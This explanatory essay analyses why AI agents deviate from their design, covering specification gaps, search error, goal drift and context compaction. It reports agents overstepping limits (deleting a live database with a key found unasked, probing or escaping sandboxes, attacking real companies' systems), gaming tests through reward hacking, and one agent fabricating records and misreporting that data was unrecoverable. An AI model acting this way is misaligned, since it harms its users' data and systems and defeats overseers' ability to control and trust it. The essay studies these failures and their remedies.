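# When an AI agent's outcomes deviate from its design: causes, detection and accountability

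## Agents, design parameters and deviation

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's ordering system. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text in response to text. People use agents to write and run code, sort email, buy goods and probe computer networks for weaknesses. Much of their appeal is that users don't have to specify each step. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes how people give the system a goal and some constraints, and the system develops the means. For example, a passenger in a driverless taxi enters a destination, and the car works out the route.

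This arrangement also makes an agent's outcomes hard to foresee, because its designers do not write out the steps and cannot list every web page, file, person or other program it will encounter. An agent can therefore produce a result that nobody specified or wanted, even if the model, the software around it and the outside services all worked as built. Engineers then want to know what caused the result and how it could have been detected, while courts and injured parties want to know who is accountable for it. Both inquiries depend on what the agent was supposed to do, which can be defined in more than one way.

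### How an agent works

No agreed line separates agents from other software. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024), a report on an expert workshop, treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans and adapts on its own, and the more directly it acts instead of advising a person. One of the report's examples is a bot that manages a store's inventory. The bot works only over the internet, but it can order physical goods for delivery to a real address.

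Suppose a retailer uses a purchasing agent to keep one item in stock at the lowest cost, with a spending limit of $50,000 a week. At the start of each run, the software around the model combines the retailer's instructions, the current stock count and notes from earlier weeks into one block of text for the model to read. The model then plans by writing text that works through the situation (stock is low, the shop needs 400 units, prices may have changed) and ends with a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a supplier's page. In the action step, the software carries out the request. It then adds the result, here the contents of the page, to the block of text as an observation, and the model reads the whole block again.

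*SkVM* (2026) describes the ordinary language-model agent as a "ReAct" loop of reasoning, tool call and observation that repeats until the task is done. In the software that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents, the loop stops when the model produces a final delivery instead of another tool request. On each pass, the software also checks whether the accumulated text has grown past a threshold and, if so, compacts it. An instruction from early in a long run may therefore reach the model later only in shortened form, or not at all.

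To work as an agent, a model needs a harness, the software that gives it instructions, memory, tools and permissions. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) argues that a harness must have three parts: a loop, without which the system answers once and stops; a tool interface, without which it cannot perceive or change anything outside its own text; and some way of managing the accumulated text, without which the loop soon breaks down. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) writes an agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, of a model M and a harness H. M proposes the next step, and H determines what M sees, what M can do, what persists between steps and how the system catches errors.

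The surroundings are everything outside the harness. For the purchasing agent, these are the suppliers' pages, the warehouse database and the staff who read its reports. The agent acts on facts from its surroundings, which change without the designers' consent.

People can easily underrate how much the harness matters, because they usually refer to agents by the name of the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) collects the evidence. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 coding tasks in one harness and six in another. This is weak evidence, because the counts are small and the comparison did not hold computing effort equal. A better controlled test kept the model fixed on 169 coding tasks and changed only a package of harness settings, and complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. Safety also varies with the harness. In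 one OpenAI evaluation, the models' tendency to break into computers outside the task was more than 100 times lower under the production harness and instructions than in the research set-up. An outcome therefore depends on the model, its harness and its surroundings, and attributing it to the model alone is rarely a complete description.

### What the designers set

Design parameters are what designers fix before the agent starts. "Designers" here means the developer, who builds the model, and the deployer, who puts the agent into service. In small projects, one person may do both. There are four kinds of design parameter.

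| Design parameter | What it settles | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The result to pursue | Keep the item in stock at the lowest cost |
| Limits | Bounds that must hold whatever the plan | Spend at most $50,000 a week |
| Permissions | What the agent may do alone, what needs approval, what is forbidden | Compare suppliers and place orders without approval |
| Expected operating conditions | The inputs, tools, services and people that the designers assume | Suppliers' pages show current prices and count in single units |

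These parameters differ in how firmly they bind. A spending cap in the ordering system's code will stop an order for $50,001. The same cap written in the agent's instructions only makes such an order less likely, because, as Gertler and colleagues point out, the model sees written guidance but nothing enforces it. They also distinguish permissions from sandboxing, which sets technical limits on what a program can reach. An agent can delete the wrong files inside a sound sandbox, which is a permission failure, and no approval policy will hold a process that has escaped its sandbox.

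Unlike the other design parameters, expected operating conditions are seldom written down by designers. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, imagine a system for optimising road traffic whose designers assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. They suspect that such assumptions are mostly "details that simply never occurred to the designer". Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind for handing tasks to agents, propose that every request define roles, resource boundaries, the frequency of progress reports and the certifications an agent needs. More documentation of this kind would help only partly, because a retailer could specify all of it without considering whether a web page counts in units or in boxes.

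### Three specifications and the gaps between them

In 2018 Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind drew a distinction that much later work has taken up. It belongs to a larger scheme, which ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* workshop also adopted, of specification (defining a system's purpose), robustness (designing it to withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it). Within specification they separated three things:

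- The **ideal specification** is what the designers want.
- The **design specification** is what they actually build into the system.
- The **revealed specification** is what the system's behaviour shows it to be doing.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the ideal, design and revealed specifications as wishes, blueprint and behaviour. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a robot that moves a mug across a room. The ideal specification is the user's wish that the robot do this within a certain time and without breaking anything. The design specification might be a formula that rewards distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or for a mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot then does with real mugs.

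One source of deviation is a design that misstates the intended goal. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) calls this misspecification, a mistake by the designer in implementing the task. An example is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

An agent's behaviour can also depart from a sound design. Shah and colleagues prompted a language model called Gopher with ten worked examples of arithmetic, each containing two unknown quantities that the model had to ask about. They instructed it to give the answer once every value was known. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" It had learned to ask at least one question, which fitted every example but not the instruction.

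Safety engineers check separately whether the specification matches people's needs and whether the finished system meets the specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the first check validation and phrases it as "did I build the right system?" The 2026 edition keeps validation beside specification at the start of the process and puts the second check, verification, at the end.

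Shah and colleagues note that a system has no unique revealed objective, because the goal that best describes its behaviour depends on the situations in which one observes it. For example, a hundred uneventful weeks of the purchasing agent's behaviour fit both "it buys as many units as the shop needs" and "it types the number of units needed into the quantity box". Nobody could tell from the records of those weeks which description was correct, because every page the agent used gave quantities in units.

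A deviation is an outcome that departs from what the designers specified or meant to specify. If D is the set of outcomes that satisfy the parameters the designers set, and I is the set they would accept from the agent given the task in hand, then an outcome is a deviation if it falls outside D, I or both. Computer engineers had nearly the same definition long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as a departure from correct service, which can happen either because the service breaks its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

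### The order for 400 cases

One week the purchasing agent finds a cheaper supplier and switches to it on its own. The switch is within its permissions and serves its objective. The new supplier charges $10 a unit, but it recently changed its order page to take quantities in cases of twelve. The agent needs 400 units and enters 400, so the supplier ships 400 cases, which is 4,800 units, and charges $48,000.

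The agent stayed within every stated limit. It spent $2,000 less than the cap, had permission to place the order, and paid the lowest unit price on offer, and the item is in stock. But the retailer had wanted to spend $4,000 and now owns twelve times what it needs, so the outcome is clearly outside I. Whether it is also outside D depends on what "lowest cost" means, which nobody had specified. The agent met its objective if the phrase means price per unit, but missed it badly if it means total spending.

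An ordinary order costs $4,000, so the twelvefold error produced an order of $48,000, just under the $50,000 cap. Had the item cost $10.50 instead of $10, the same order would have come to $50,400 and an enforced cap would have blocked it. The cap worked as a limit on spending, but the retailer had no limit on quantity, and had lacked one for months without harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems could fail catastrophically, makes the general point that an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe, and that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the surroundings and the actions open to the system.

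This happened only because the agent chose a supplier that nobody had chosen for it and that supplier's page departed from the conditions the designers had assumed (a simple case of distribution shift). An entry of 400 would have meant 400 single units with the old supplier, or with the new supplier before the change. A more careful agent might have noticed the label on the page or the total at checkout, so the model is arguably not blameless. But it met every limit set for it, the harness enforced the cap, and the supplier shipped what the form specified.

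### Hard cases

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that astonished human experts and was pivotal to its win. Krakovna and colleagues compare this move, known as Move 37, with the behavior of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm's reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Both solutions were novel and satisfied the stated objective, but the designers wanted to win the game and did not want the block flipped. Only the flipped block is therefore a deviation, however unexpected Move 37 was. Krakovna and colleagues add that such solutions lie on a spectrum and that there is no objective way to tell the good from the bad. This is a drawback of any definition of deviation that depends on what people want, but ignoring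 what they want would be worse, because the order for 400 cases would then count as a success on the literal reading.

A harder case is an outcome that breaks a limit but pleases everyone. Suppose the purchasing agent exceeds its cap by spending $55,000 the week before a port strike, and the shop is then the only one in town with stock. This outcome falls inside I but outside D, so the definition counts it as a deviation. That seems right because, even if the retailer is delighted, it now knows that the cap does not stop the agent from overspending.

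**A system can follow a bad design exactly.** Amazon once developed a tool to rate job applicants from one to five stars, using the résumés of people it had already hired. The tool favoured applicants who resembled past hires, as its design implied, and marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner treat this as misspecification. On their reading, Amazon wanted strong candidates, so the tool deviated from Amazon's aim even though it followed its design.

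That judgement depends mostly on "what Amazon wanted". Rudner and Toner say that the ideal for social media recommenders would "presumably" be to keep users engaged without radicalising some of them. They are right to hedge, because designers may be indifferent to a harm or may intend it. The outcome then lies inside both I and D, and there is harm without deviation. This is why Rudner and Toner regard a good match between what designers want and how a system behaves as necessary for a responsible system but not sufficient. After an accident, the designers are the main witnesses to what they wanted, and they have a strong incentive to remember better intentions than they had. Requirements, emails and test plans that date from before the run are therefore stronger evidence of I than anything people say afterwards.

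**Ordinary random variation.** Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* by repeating desktop tasks. An agent built on GPT-5, since superseded, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. Random word choice explains only part of the difference. When the researchers removed this randomness from three smaller models, two became more reliable and one became less reliable, and all three still failed to repeat some of their successes.

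If the design called for success every time, each of those failures is a deviation, and randomness is its cause. But designers who know that their agent varies may specify a rate instead, for example that 19 orders in 20 must be right. A single wrong order is then within the design, and only a rate of wrong orders above one in 20 is a deviation. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this by calling a system dependable if it avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Severity matters as well as frequency, because a tolerance for the occasional wrong colour of packaging does not cover $44,000 of surplus stock. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures the consistency of an agent's outcomes separately from the consistency of its paths. Two runs that fill the shelf at the same price through different suppliers involve no deviation, unless the designers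 also prescribed the path.

**Deliberate misuse.** An employee tells the purchasing agent to send $3,000 of goods to the employee's home. The retailer did not want that, but I contains only what the designers would accept *from the agent*, not everything they would like to be true. If the retailer left delivery addresses to staff rules and the annual audit, the agent did what its designers meant it to do, and the employee is responsible for the theft. Kenton and colleagues similarly reserve "misalignment" for harms that stem from a fault by the system's designers, and list malicious use and accidental misuse as separate problems. If the retailer had meant the agent to refuse private addresses, the same delivery would be both misuse and a deviation. Avižienis and colleagues call the opening that a misuser exploits in such a case a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that lets an external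 fault do harm.

**An instruction with no specified outcome.** The definition is under most strain where nobody settled what the result should be. Huang (2026), in the Tech Policy Press essay *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, starts from an investor who spent days building a software prototype with a coding agent from the company Replit. He wrote key constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, invented four thousand fake user records, and told him that the lost data was beyond recovery, which was false. (Whether an agent in such a case makes a mistake or commits a knowing violation is a separate question.)

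Huang argues that people authorise tasks and software checks single operations, but no one checks outcomes, which is where harm occurs. An approval record could list forty-seven permitted steps without showing their combined result. Huang's test for whether an instruction defines a task is whether anyone can formally specify the expected outcome. If no one can, the instruction grants a licence instead. By that standard, most open-ended use of agents is licensing, and after a bad result it makes little sense to ask how far the agent strayed from an outcome that nobody had specified.

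Huang's test has some merit, but it goes further than the DeepMind framework from which it is derived. In that framework, Tomašev and colleagues make delegation conditional on precise verification of the outcome. If a task is too subjective or complex to verify, however, they propose splitting it into smaller pieces until each piece can be verified. They also allow open-ended delegation, in which an agent has authority to set its own sub-goals, as long as suitable safeguards are in place.

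The test also relies too heavily on missing formality as evidence of a missing wish. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) distinguishes a gap in what a person wants from a gap in how the person expressed it. Someone who asks for "a database" may have a specific database in mind. The desktop experiments suggest that gaps in expression are common and make agents fail more often. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to spell out what the evaluators were looking for, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. If a person has a definite wish, I exists, and an outcome can fall outside it even if nobody wrote the wish down.

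The investor's request left the finished product open, but his constraints became part of the agent's design parameters when he typed them. A deletion that broke those constraints would be a deviation, whatever the product should have been. Another of Huang's examples is clearer. A researcher at Meta told an email agent to suggest deletions and take no action until she approved. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk.

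The licence argument holds only where the wish itself is open and no limit applies. If the retailer tells its agent to "do something useful with the spare shelf" and the agent fills it with umbrellas, the manager may be disappointed, but the outcome is not a deviation because there was no specification, written or unwritten, to deviate from.

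## Planning as a cause of deviation

The order for 400 cases began when the purchasing agent looked for cheaper suppliers, which was part of its job. An agent may deviate from its design parameters while planning because it picks a plan whose score is wrong, adds steps that nobody requested, loses track of its limits during a long run, or makes small errors that accumulate. Simple arithmetic explains much of the deviation caused by wrong scores and accumulating errors. The evidence on added steps and lost limits comes from experiments and from a few accidents that the people involved described in detail.

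### Picking the plan with the best score

An agent that compares plans has to score them, either with a number, such as a price or the share of software tests a program passes, or with a model's judgement that one plan looks better than another. Both are imperfect estimates of what the designers care about, so some plans rank highly because the score overrates them.

A small model shows how much this matters. Write a plan's score as S = V + E, where V is the plan's true value to the designers and E is the error in the score. Suppose that V and E are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero, so that zero stands for the average plan. The best prediction of V from S is then a straight line through zero, with a slope equal to the covariance of V and S divided by the variance of S. Because E is independent of V, that covariance is simply the variance of V, which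 gives

expected V for a plan with score s = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

If the error and the true value have equal variances, the fraction is 1/2, so a plan's expected true value is half its score. If the error has three times the standard deviation of the true value, its variance is nine times as large, and the fraction falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 1/10.

Searching through more plans widens the gap between the chosen plan's score and its true value. In the case with the larger error, the best of 100 independent plans scores about 7.9 standard deviations of V on average, of which 0.8 is true value and 7.1 is error. The best of 10,000 averages 12.2, of which 1.2 is true value. Searching a hundred times as many plans adds more than four standard deviations to the score but less than half of one to the true value. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. A purchasing agent collecting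 quotes from hundreds of suppliers would run into it, because a disproportionate number of the cheapest quotes would have outdated prices, missing delivery charges or a misread pack size.

The model shows that the winning plan will disappoint, which is a much weaker result than showing that it will do harm. The winner is still better than the average plan, and the longer search still improved it a little. Showing harm would require further assumptions. It would be enough, for example, if whatever inflates the score also tended to reduce true value. When the correlation between V and E is more negative than −SD(V)/SD(E), a higher score predicts a *worse* plan. This is impossible if the two standard deviations are equal, since no correlation goes below −1, but if the error's standard deviation is three times that of true value, any correlation below −1/3 is enough.

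The bell curve is also an optimistic assumption. If extreme errors are far more common than it implies, but extreme true values are not, then the top-scoring plan in a very long search ranks first almost entirely because of error, and its expected true value falls towards that of an average plan. The harm depends on what the agent can do. An average plan is probably harmless if the agent can only suggest suppliers, but it might not be if the agent has the password to a live database.

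In reward hacking, an agent scores well by skipping the intended work. For example, a program can pass its tests by copying the expected answers. Reported rates vary greatly with the task and the model. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing command-line programs from their documentation and a copy that the agents could run but not read. The rules forbade copying the original, going online, or wrapping the original in new code. Although the researchers had chosen these programs partly because agents cheat less on them than on others, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in most of its runs, so they excluded its scores.

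Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a harsher test in 2026 while investigating four incidents in which its models entered real companies' systems. It set simulated engineering tasks that an agent could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Claude Mythos 5 in 59%, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that the main reason for the differences is reward hacking learned in flawed training tasks. Its best evidence comes from a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it deliberately trained on tasks that encouraged reward hacking. In a simulation based on an incident involving OpenAI's models, that version attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

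These tasks had no honest solution, so their rates are weak evidence about everyday work. Rates were much lower during Mythos 5's training, where an automated classifier flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of episodes, depending on the stage, because the model had recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the argument was some version of "the tests won't check this". The classifier would have missed any cheating that the model did not write about. Difficulty seems to matter a great deal. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), from a non-profit with access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concludes that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to complete them.

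### Steps nobody asked for

The user sets a goal, and the agent breaks it into subgoals. Each subgoal may have its own requirements, which create more subgoals. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes what can go wrong as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. Its examples are mild, such as an agent that keeps searching a topic after finding what it needs, or a checking agent that keeps rejecting answers that are good enough. The same process is more dangerous when a subgoal requires the agent to gain access or delete something.

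On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, is the most direct account. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had told it how to handle one, and it chose to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

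To do that, the agent needed an access key, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web domains, but the key also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent one request. Nine seconds later, by Crane's account, the live database was gone, along with the backups stored in the same volume. Crane's team restored a three-month-old copy, and he spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

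Each step makes some sense given the one before it. The mismatch needed repair, the agent chose to repair it with a deletion, the deletion required a key, and keys are stored in files. Programmers often clear test volumes and look up credentials. But together, these steps took the agent from the test system to the live one, and from a routine job to an irreversible act, without requiring a person's approval at any point.

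Railway's account differs from Crane's in places. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when he believed three months of data might be lost for good. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, reports that the company later recovered the database in full. Crane complained that every Railway key gave full access. According to Abdelwahab, narrower keys existed, but the page for creating keys did not make that option obvious. Both men had a business interest in how people read the event, but they agree that nobody asked for a deletion, that the agent found the key by itself, and that Railway's system carried out the request at once with no way to undo it.

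Crane also asked the agent why it had made the deletion. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. This "confession" is weak evidence of the cause, though it got much of the attention. The model wrote it afterwards, in reply to a question, and a language model can write a plausible explanation of a log whether or not the explanation is true.

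Agents also widen the scope of a task in less dramatic ways, by completing it and then doing more of the same kind of thing. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office work in simulated copies of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and file services. Claude Opus 4.6, asked for a one-time clean-up of an inbox, created more than 23 permanent filters. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to lock down sensitive files, also withdrew public access to a blog draft that its owner had shared on purpose.

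ClawsBench shows that the harness can affect how often a model acts unsafely. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took unsafe actions in 23% of safety trials on OpenClaw, which blocks any command not on a short list, and in 33% on Google's Gemini CLI, whose default safeguards allow more. These rates include errors other than overreach, such as obeying instructions that someone had planted in a document. Probing the test's own infrastructure is closer to pure overreach, and GPT-5.4 made 1,471 such calls on the Codex harness and 25 on OpenClaw. These results don't mean that a model company's own harness is always riskier, since overall rates of unsafe action on Claude Code and Codex were within three percentage points of those on OpenClaw.

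Agents without documentation for the office services did almost no harm, mainly because they could do almost nothing, completing at most 8% of the ordinary tasks on OpenClaw. Documentation made them more useful but also more dangerous, and a page of written rules offset part of the added danger. Some overreach is therefore a side effect of competence, and a low rate of unsafe actions is reassuring only if the agent can also do its job.

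### Limits that fade during a run

An agent may follow a limit at the start of a run and break it later. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, designed an experiment that much later work builds on. They had agents manage a simulated investment fund and gave them one goal, such as maximising profit. During the run they sent the agents news stories and emails from colleagues and investors that promoted a rival goal, such as cutting emissions, but never told them to switch. They measured goal drift as the drop in the share of the budget spent on stocks that served the original goal, compared with a run without this pressure. For example, if the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2.

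All four models drifted to some degree. When the prompt merely stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, which means most of the agents abandoned most of their task. With the goals reversed, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37, so the models did not drift only towards a goal they already favoured. Drift was worse when the agents had first spent a long time on a temporary goal they were supposed to drop later.

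Those were 2024 models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps, except in GPT-4o-mini, which was included for comparison. The newer models were then given a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and continued it for ten more steps. Several moved further from the goal, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady in their own runs, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. The most likely explanation is that a language model continues the text in front of it, and a long record of off-goal actions makes another such action more probable. Newer models are clearly better at keeping to a goal, but this still depends partly on whether the earlier actions in the record kept to it.

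Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in software work in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. Their agents handled 12 coding requests in a row under a standing rule, while comments in the code argued against it. In one setting, the rule required the agent to skip a repeated security check for speed, and the comments argued for security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth request, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly kept to it.

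The drift was mainly towards security and privacy. It is still a deviation, like the overspending before the port strike, even if some readers see it as an improvement on the instructions. A deployer with a good reason for the rule, such as a test system with no real users, would get code that it had explicitly ruled out. The agents were also far more likely to break rules that conflicted with preferences learned in training than rules that agreed with them, which suggests that forgetting was not the only cause.

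Drift can level off as a run gets longer. *Drift No More?* (2025) found this in conversation experiments, where simple reminders of the goal also lowered the level at which drift settled.

In all of these tests, the instruction stayed in the text that the model was reading. Compaction, which shortens that text by summarizing it, can remove an instruction. Meta researcher Summer Yue, in an account reproduced by Willison (2026), says this happened with her email agent, which was supposed to wait for her approval before deleting anything. The routine had worked on a small test inbox, for weeks according to Fortune (2026). Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out the instruction. She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

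Compaction may not fully explain the agent's behavior. The screenshots that Willison describes show her writing "Do not do that" and then "Stop don't do anything" while the agent carried on, and losing an earlier instruction does not explain why these new ones had no effect. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files but might have missed something.

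Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a controlled version of this case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. An agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox under the same kind of instruction, and after compaction the user sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted mail without approval in 30. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted mail without approval in 28 of those (about 37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) in which the summary included the instruction.

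That is still a correlation, since a summary that drops the rule may be worse in other ways too. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the cause directly, using agents that worked under rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Across seven models, compaction raised the rate of violations from 0% to 30%. Chen then edited the summaries by hand for one model, GLM-5.1. The agent broke the rule 60% of the time when it was cut from the summary and never when it was put back. A long text that still contained the rule did not cause violations either, so the missing words were the cause, at least for this model.

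Chen also found that compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for a company's own policies, such as a spending limit or a required language, but by only 6 points for norms that models learn in training, such as not exposing secret keys. This is a problem for deployers, because their own rules exist only in the text that the harness shortens.

The models in these two studies were mostly small or mid-sized, but Salle and colleagues found the same loss in stronger ones. In the program-rebuilding task, the first summary of a run dropped an average of about one of the three rules against cheating, and the tenth dropped about two, even though the summary prompt included a request for constraints to keep. In 44 real coding sessions, compaction lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can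 reread its files to work out what it is building, but the files don't record that it was supposed to leave a certain folder alone. The two models with the largest context windows scored about the same no matter how often compaction occurred, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the problem. But lost rules did not explain the cheating in these runs, because it started before the first compaction.

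Keeping the rule in the text is not always enough. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted mail without approval in 13 of 100 sessions. The summaries had often described the task as deleting mail, which contradicted the instruction.

Anthropic measured how quickly a restated limit loses its force. Claude Mythos 5 had been attacking real systems during a security exercise, and Anthropic reran the model from points near its harmful actions with a reminder inserted. The reminder told it to interact only with the systems that its task named. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. The results with it depended on how many turns of the model's own activity came between the reminder and the action:

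| Turns between reminder and action | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

After three turns the full reminder was still in the model's context, but it had less than half its initial effect. Anthropic calls this momentum and found the same pattern in two of the other incidents. It resembles the inherited drift that Menon and colleagues found, in which a record of off-goal actions led models to take more of them. The percentages come from edited reruns of one unusual transcript, so they should not be read as general rates. But they suggest that a limit stated once, at the start of a run of several hundred turns, is a much weaker safeguard than it looks.

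### Small errors over many steps

If a task takes 100 steps, all of them have to be right, and errors are independent, an agent that is right 99% of the time on each step has only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of finishing without an error. To raise that chance to 90%, the agent needs to be right about 99.9% of the time on each step.

That figure depends heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently, because per-step reliability alone does not determine how often the whole task succeeds. Suppose every step in a run depends on whether the agent has understood the supplier's order form, so that the steps are either all right or all wrong. An agent that understands the form in 99% of runs gets 99% of its steps right overall, and 99% of its runs are flawless. At the other extreme, an agent that makes exactly one error in every run of 100 steps also gets 99% of its steps right, but it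 never completes a flawless run.

Real errors do tend to cluster. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found evidence of this in repeated desktop tasks, though for whole attempts rather than single steps. In ten attempts per task, the GPT-5 agent succeeded at least once on 78% of the tasks and every time on 36%. If every attempt at every task had had the same independent chance of success, the 78% figure would imply a chance of about 14% per attempt, and the agent would almost never have succeeded ten times in a row. Evidently some tasks were easy for it and others were nearly hopeless.

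The compaction results of Salle and colleagues show something similar within runs. The first summary lost about 31% of the rules. If each later summary had independently lost 31% of the remaining rules, almost none would have survived the tenth, but about a third did. Part of the reason is that these figures average over models that differ too much for the average to describe any of them well. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.5.

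For a given per-step error rate, clustering makes flawless runs more common but bad runs worse. If an error leaves something misleading in the record, the next error becomes more likely, as it did for the models that took over a drifting run. Reliability may also fall as a run gets longer. An agent that is right 99% of the time for 50 steps and 98% of the time for the next 50 has a 22% chance of a flawless run, and a test that stopped after 50 steps would not reveal the decline.

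Agents can also notice and correct errors, which changes the chance of success more than anything else. If an agent repairs half of its errors before they matter, the effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance that 100 steps end well rises from 37% to 61%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance rises to 90%. Agents can finish long software tasks because they can detect errors through failing tests and easily restore files.

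An agent can recover from an error only if something reveals the error and there is a way to undo it. No failing test revealed the problem with the order for 400 cases, and the purchase was hard to reverse once the supplier had shipped. A dropped rule is similar, because each new summary is based on the last one and nothing in it shows that a rule is missing. Attempted repairs can also cause harm. The PocketOS agent was trying to fix a credential problem when it deleted the database, and Abdelwahab remarks that agents that make a mistake tend to keep going and sometimes make things worse. An estimate that counts every attempted repair as a success will therefore overstate how often agents recover.

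### Clearer instructions, permission to stop and narrower permissions

Many of these deviations look avoidable. A sceptic could reasonably blame people rather than planning, because people give agents vague goals, no way to give up, and far more access than they need. Good evidence supports each part of this argument, although some remedies work better than others.

Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every model in the investment experiments of Arike and colleagues. The same approach helped less when Menon and colleagues tried it on newer models. A more explicit prompt eliminated GPT-5-mini's remaining drift but did little for most of the others. The clearest result comes from Anthropic's reruns of an incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. Without any intervention,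 the model took some action against the company in 69% of reruns. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining action was only reading. A firm note from the user cut it to zero. Evidence that the company was real made no difference, so the reduction depended on a clear statement about authorisation.

Written rules can also fail outright, as they did for Crane's agent, which had explicit rules against destructive actions. In ClawsBench, the added safety rules required agents to reject instructions embedded in documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified a legal notice against amending certain contracts, dismissed it as an embedded instruction, and amended all five contracts.

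When an agent breaks rules because compaction dropped them, the fix is fairly simple. Chen had the harness copy the rules back into the text after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens (fragments of words), and violations returned to 0% in all seven models. Wang and colleagues stored users' constraints separately from the summary and kept over 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary compaction. Because the reminder to Mythos 5 stopped working so quickly, repeating the important rules just before risky actions would probably help too.

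Giving an agent permission to stop seems to work best before it has invested in an alternative. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the machine that an internal research model was supposed to attack shut down automatically. The model went looking for it and ended up in other companies' systems. Anthropic reran the episode with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. When the reruns started from the point where the model discovered that the target was gone, it quit within four turns every time. When they started from a later point, where the model was already debating whether the internet it could reach was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of them.

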